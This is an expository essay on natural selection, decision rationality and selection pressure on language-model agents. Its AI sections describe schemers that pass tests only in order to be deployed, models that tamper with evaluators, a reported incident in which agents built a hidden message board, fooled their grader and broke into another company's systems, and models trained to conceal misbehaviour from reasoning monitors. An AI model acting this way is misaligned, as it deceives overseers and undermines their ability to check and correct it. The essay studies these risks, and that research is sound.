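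A trader could not money-pump this bird by selling it exclusive access to one food, because it would rank the foods consistently. If it had to eat the same food on both days, its chance of survival would be 59% with moths, 52% with beetles and 49% with seeds. Its choices form a cycle only because the value of each food depends on what else will be available tomorrow. The advantage of each choice in the cycle is also small, at one percentage point or less, so selection for these choices would be weak.

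A later model produces cyclic preferences even if the animal's reserves stay the same. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes this 2014 work by McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston on animals that maximize their long-term rate of energy gain. The model assumes that the options available now help predict those available soon, and that at least one kind of prey takes a different amount of time to handle than the others. The best choices can then be A over B, B over C and C over A. The same reasoning applies to a developer who renovates one house at a time, since a slow renovation may make her miss the chance to buy another.

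Waite also built a model in which selection could favour intransitive choices, though he did not claim it explained his jays' behaviour. Cyclic choices are therefore poor evidence that an animal fails to maximize fitness, unless an observer knows what the animal expects to find next.

### Whether "winning" settles what is rational

Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni, who work on AI safety, argue that winning cannot settle which norms of rationality are right, though some writers on rationality hold that the right way to decide is whichever way wins. Clifton and DiGiovanni consider four things "winning" could mean.

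The need to avoid dominated choices shows at most that an agent must behave as if it had some set of probabilities and utilities. It does not determine which ones, or require the agent to calculate with them. An agent could use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, choose one of the plans those ranges allow, and still never accept a sure loss.

Results about doing well in the long run, such as those for no-regret learners, assume that an agent can keep trying and can see how each attempt turned out. They don't help with a decision that can go irreversibly wrong the first time.

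Past success is a good guide to future success only if whatever caused it is still at work. We need some reason besides past success to believe that it is, or the argument is circular.

People sometimes reject a decision rule because it recommends something that seems intuitively absurd. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that this objection does not judge the rule by its consequences, which were supposed to be what mattered.

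They conclude that people also need principles they accept for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. This is a convincing argument that winning cannot single out one correct norm, but a less convincing reason to ignore winning altogether. An agent with cyclic preferences loses money to a persistent trader, and that is a good reason to change them.

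Selection supplies a definite standard, the share of wealth or population that a type keeps, but people need not adopt it, and Samuelson did not when he rejected the Kelly rule. Survival also shows only past success. Desert plants that germinate every seed, for example, do well only until the first drought.

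## Language-model agents under selection

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a task and tools to carry it out. Companies copy the agents that work well and drop the ones that don't, so selection can act on agents as it does on firms. Researchers can see what selection has changed more easily in these agents than in a jay or a bacterium, because they can read an agent's instructions.

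### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which 20 agents answered arithmetic questions. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

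Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, customers cared about accuracy, and a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent paid one unit for every token it wrote. (A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one.)

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite its prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a replacement agent. Neither the rewriting model nor the agents had any information about the payment rules. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback on whether their answers were right.

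Rewriting might change behaviour even without selection, so Pilgrim and colleagues added a control condition with no payments and no bankruptcies. In each round of the control, rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced two other agents, also chosen at random. Each of the three conditions had ten runs, and all used the same ten sets of questions.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
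|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Control | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

The payment rules explain the direction of these changes. In the first market, an agent must be right 80% of the time to break even, and three wrong answers in a row bankrupt a newcomer. At the starting accuracy of 37%, an agent loses 215 units a round on average. In the second market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, however bad its answers are.

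Accuracy also rose by 29 percentage points in the control, which had no selection, perhaps because rewritten prompts tend to ask for more careful work. With only ten runs this rise was not statistically significant, but if it was real, rewriting alone could account for about half of the improvement in the first market. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in that market than in the control (p = 0.041). The evidence from the second market is stronger, because accuracy fell to 10% there while it rose in the control.

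Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though nobody there paid for wrong answers. This model multiplies large numbers badly unless it writes out its working, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Selection for short answers therefore removed the working and, with it, most of the correct answers. By the last rounds, some prompts in the second market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check calculations.

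Selection was also harsher in the second market. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. The average agent in the last round still lost money, using 160 tokens and earning only 100 units. As in Alchian's race, selection favoured the agents that did best relative to the others.

The experiment is good evidence that selection can produce competence when buyers pay for it and can destroy it when they pay for something else. However, the experiment used one model, one kind of question and an artificial market in which agents never traded with each other. It also did not test whether selection favours agents with goals of their own. An observer could predict the market's direction by assuming that it was trying to make money, although no agent in it was trying to do so. This is as-if maximization by a population,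 as in the desert plants' seed banks.

### Different motives with the same score

Developers also select within a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring system gives each attempt a reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. The *behavioral selection model* is a way of predicting what kinds of motivation this produces. It treats a model's behaviour as the result of many internal patterns, each of which makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to highly rewarded actions.

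Suppose that a developer trains a coding agent and rewards it for each automated test its program passes. Every task has ten tests, but one of them is mistaken and rejects correct code. An agent that simply wants to write correct code passes nine. At least three other kinds of agent could pass all ten:

- **A reward seeker** wants a high score and does whatever the tests require.
- **A schemer** wants something in the distant future, such as power or a world full of paperclips. It passes the tests because agents that score badly do not get deployed, and it needs to be deployed to get what it wants.
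- **A bundle of habits** has no overall aim. It has learned to write tidy code in most situations and to satisfy odd tests when it meets them.

Training cannot select among the reward seeker, the schemer and the bundle of habits, because they take the same actions and get the same reward. It does select against the agent that the developer wanted, which scores one point less. The three would behave differently in new situations. If developers credibly offered a high reward for doing something harmful, the reward seeker would accept and so expose itself. A schemer that suspected a test would refuse. The bundle of habits would respond according to which habits the offer triggered.

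A motive can survive training even if it leads to high reward only indirectly. Suppose an agent wants a large number in the log file that records its scores. If it cannot edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, and training will strengthen the motive along with everything else that helped. But if it can edit the file without changing the reward used in training, acting on the motive this way earns no reward, so training does not strengthen it.

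Schemers might be more common than reward seekers among the possible outcomes, because many different long-term goals could lead to scheming, while only a few kinds of motive count as seeking reward. But a schemer has to work out each time that a high score serves its long-term goal, which a reward seeker doesn't have to do. Acting from habit is faster still but works badly in unfamiliar tasks. Developers also test models before releasing them, which works against open reward seekers and could help schemers that behave well whenever they suspect a test.

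These arguments concern what training could produce and do not establish how likely each outcome is. Training also stops well short of the optimum. A model cannot learn an exploit it never tries, and if early penalties teach it to avoid one kind of exploit, it may never find a subtler version that would have earned a higher reward. Much of a current model's behaviour still comes from the human text it was first trained on. Under the behavioral selection model, a high score is weak evidence of any particular goal, or of any goal at all. As with the money pump, behaviour that fits one objective usually fits many others.

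### Reward hacking

In AI research, *reward hacking* means that a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task well. It is an example of Goodhart's law and of short-horizon optimization in an AI agent. The agent gets its score at the end of the task, so later consequences, such as a customer finding that the agent's code doesn't work, don't affect which behaviours training strengthens.

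In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tasks that required tools. Each task offered realistic shortcuts. A model could skip a required check, infer the answer from information stored near the task, or tamper with the functions that evaluated its work.

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3, which took such shortcuts 0.6% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning, which took them 13.9% of the time. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks. Across the study, models wrote out a reason for the shortcut in 72% of cases, often presenting it as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

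This fits the idea that training for reward strengthens whatever earns reward, but the evidence comes from one pair of models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, calls the comparison suggestive and warns that the rates depend heavily on the tasks and the set-up. Other models in the study had cheating rates close to zero on standard tasks, so reinforcement learning does not always lead to frequent cheating. But their rates rose on harder versions of the tasks. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while they can still find an honest solution.

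How well a cheating agent does over a longer period depends on how its work is checked. Suppose a company inspects one task in ten, recognizes every shortcut in the tasks it inspects, and withdraws an agent the first time it finds one. An agent that cheats on 13.9% of tasks would have about a 75% chance of being withdrawn within 100 tasks, compared with about 6% for an agent that cheats on 0.6%. If the company never inspects anything and pays for high scores, the agent that cheats more often may well do better.

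More reinforcement learning may not help if the reward leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests in simple grid worlds, where an agent can see its reward but not a separate measure of safety. Even without training on these tasks, leading models scored well on the reward and worse on the safety measure, and reinforcement learning did not correct the problem. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task.

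*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a much larger incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had placed roughly 1,200 agents in separate computing environments and given each a cybersecurity task. The agents found a software registry that all of them could reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents later helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. They also found that some agents refused or held back, and that some helped others without gaining anything. Brennan and colleagues note that none of this establishes how the agents came to behave as they did.

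### Choosing between a task and a rule

Brennan and colleagues use the lineage model from the valley and plateau nest example to study agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Copies of one agent replace the animals. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions for every copy, and only the copies that took that action reproduce.

Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and good conduct 20% of the time, and each successful copy leaves three copies.

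| Share of copies that choose the task | Chance that a given copy succeeds | Long-run growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.82 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.58 |
| 99% | 79% | 1.18 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

As with the nests, the population of copies grows fastest when its mix of choices matches the environment's frequencies, even though a single copy does best by always choosing the task. Any other mix slows growth by the relative entropy D, which also measures the cost of a trader's mistaken beliefs.

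Brennan and colleagues compare three ways of making the choice. An agent that always pursues the task does well in a *sandbox*, a training environment that rewards only the task, but fails when its conduct also matters.

A second agent gives each objective a fixed weight and is more likely to choose whichever has the higher weighted score. Suppose that following a rule scores 5 and completing the task scores 2. Under the model's formula, the agent breaks the rule about 5% of the time. If the task becomes valuable enough to score 10, the agent breaks the rule more than 99% of the time, even if people would never approve. The same problem arises with any fixed positive weight on the task if the task becomes valuable enough.

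The third agent learns by counting how often the environment has rewarded each action in each kind of situation, and it chooses actions in proportion to those counts. If people supply the rewards, its choices gradually come to match their judgements, a process Brennan and colleagues call *socialization*.

Socialization can wear off. Suppose an agent starts with one imaginary success for each action and then meets 98 situations in which people reward it only for following a rule. It now breaks the rule 1% of the time. If its developers then move it to a sandbox, it breaks the rule 10% of the time after ten situations and half the time after 98. An agent with ten times as much experience would take roughly ten times as long to reach half. An agent that remembered only its last 50 situations would lose everything it had learned from people after 50 in the sandbox.

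A built-in prohibition avoids this because later experience cannot change it. It suits cases where a single violation would be disastrous and people are confident that the rule is right. But if the rule is wrong, the agent cannot learn that from experience.

The model's weak point is again the assumption that every copy faces the same conditions. This assumption holds when a scandal or a new law affects every copy at once, but not when a thousand copies serve a thousand customers with independent wishes. Brennan and colleagues also found that the training target and the amount of memory both affected results in experiments with small neural networks, but they do not claim that deployed language models work the same way. If an agent matches its environment, a badly designed environment can socialize it into bad behaviour as effectively as a well-designed one can socialize it into good behaviour.

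### Breeding and wild evolution

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would favour selfish AI systems, meaning systems that spread themselves at the expense of people, whether or not they intend to. AI systems differ, developers copy and modify the successful ones, and some spread more than others, so Lewontin's conditions hold. He expected competing companies and armies to hand over more decisions to AI, because those that hold back will fall behind. An agent whose only rule is to avoid getting caught has more options than one that never breaks the law, and so will tend to outperform it. Hendrycks also doubted that the forces that sustain altruism among animals, such as kinship and the exchange of favours, would protect people from far more capable systems.

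The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Those conditions hold in dog breeding as well as in the wild, and many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. They argue that which traits are selected depends on who controls reproduction. Because people decide which AI systems to build, copy and release, they consider the systems domesticated and expect them to have whatever traits their breeders want. Developers also redesign systems in large steps and borrow ideas from one another, which makes the process less like natural selection.

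Boudry and Friederich think domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could select for lethal AI much as some people breed fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could pose a grave danger if they "go feral" and copy themselves without supervision.

In a second exchange in 2026, *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that AI systems could pass on what they learn during their lifetimes and improve their own designs without waiting for useful random mutations. After Boudry published a critique, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders judge a complex system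 by its behaviour and may miss rare failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to.

If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. A million uses would produce about 100 disasters.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also selected for behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Boudry also argues that a language model cannot deceive in the biological sense, because a moth whose wing pattern fools birds leaves more offspring, but a deployed model's future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone.

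This is a fair description of a model after training ends, but it leaves out training itself. If an answer that fools the scoring system earns a higher reward, training strengthens whatever produced it. Brennan and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it. Training therefore selected for concealment even though the researchers fully controlled the models' reproduction.

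The arithmetic market is another breeding programme that went wrong, because the people who set the payment rule rewarded the wrong thing. Like Hendrycks's selfish systems, its agents kept their costs low and gave customers useless answers, but none of them pursued its own interests or escaped anyone's control. Domestication therefore seems a better description of current AI systems than wild evolution, but it is less reassuring than the comparison with spaniels suggests.

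### Whether narrow goals survive

If AI systems did compete freely, selection might also affect their goals. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. A brilliant agent might, for example, care only about making paperclips. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace accepts that such an agent is possible but argues that competition would eliminate it.

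The argument is that protecting a fixed goal slows an agent down. As a paperclip maximizer learns more, its picture of the world changes, and it must keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It must also resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that values intelligence and open options for their own sake doesn't have to do either. If this extra work slowed the maximizer's growth by even 0.1% per period, its resources relative to the rival's would halve about every 700 periods. lumpenspace expects the winners to be agents that seek ever more intelligence, and does not expect them to be kind to people.

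Critics replied that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds someone could build, and that nobody thinks competition makes all goals equally likely. This is a dispute about how to define the thesis. A more substantial objection is that the paperclip maximizer can pursue intelligence as a means. Christiano's argument about patience implies that it would gather resources and knowledge as eagerly as its rival for a very long time. lumpenspace grants this but doubts that the original goal would survive so much learning. The answer then depends on the size of the paperclip maximizer's supposed disadvantage, which the essay does not measure.

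Selection may also not favour intelligence. One reader pointed to ants, which are very successful without being clever, and suggested that vast numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might beat a few brilliant ones. lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing for control of the world. In the token market, though, the agents that spread were the ones that thought least. That market was far simpler than the rich environments the essay has in mind, but it shows that selection favours thinking only when an agent gains more from it than it uses up.

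According to the essay, the strongest objection is that an agent with a narrow goal might take permanent control of everything before slower selection could remove it. lumpenspace replies that keeping power would require more and more intelligence, as it did for past empires. This is plausible for an agent that faces new threats, but an agent without rivals could be quite inefficient and still keep control.

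### Planning ahead

None of these experiments shows whether agents that plan further ahead outlast those that don't. The arithmetic agents had no memory, so they could not plan from one round to the next. Thaman's models differed in much more than their horizons. Replying to Boudry, one reader noted that AI agents can sustain longer and longer tasks, but an agent may work on one task for days and still optimize only its final score. A fair test would give the same model different horizons and run a market long enough for the agents' early choices to affect their own survival.

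Theory also gives reason to expect mixed results. An agent can survive because its goal is already to do what selection rewards, or because it has a different goal and is patient enough to do what selection rewards in the meantime. The first kind needs no foresight as long as conditions stay the same. The silent calculators did not have to understand their market to spread through it, but a change in the payment rule would have bankrupted most of them within a few rounds.
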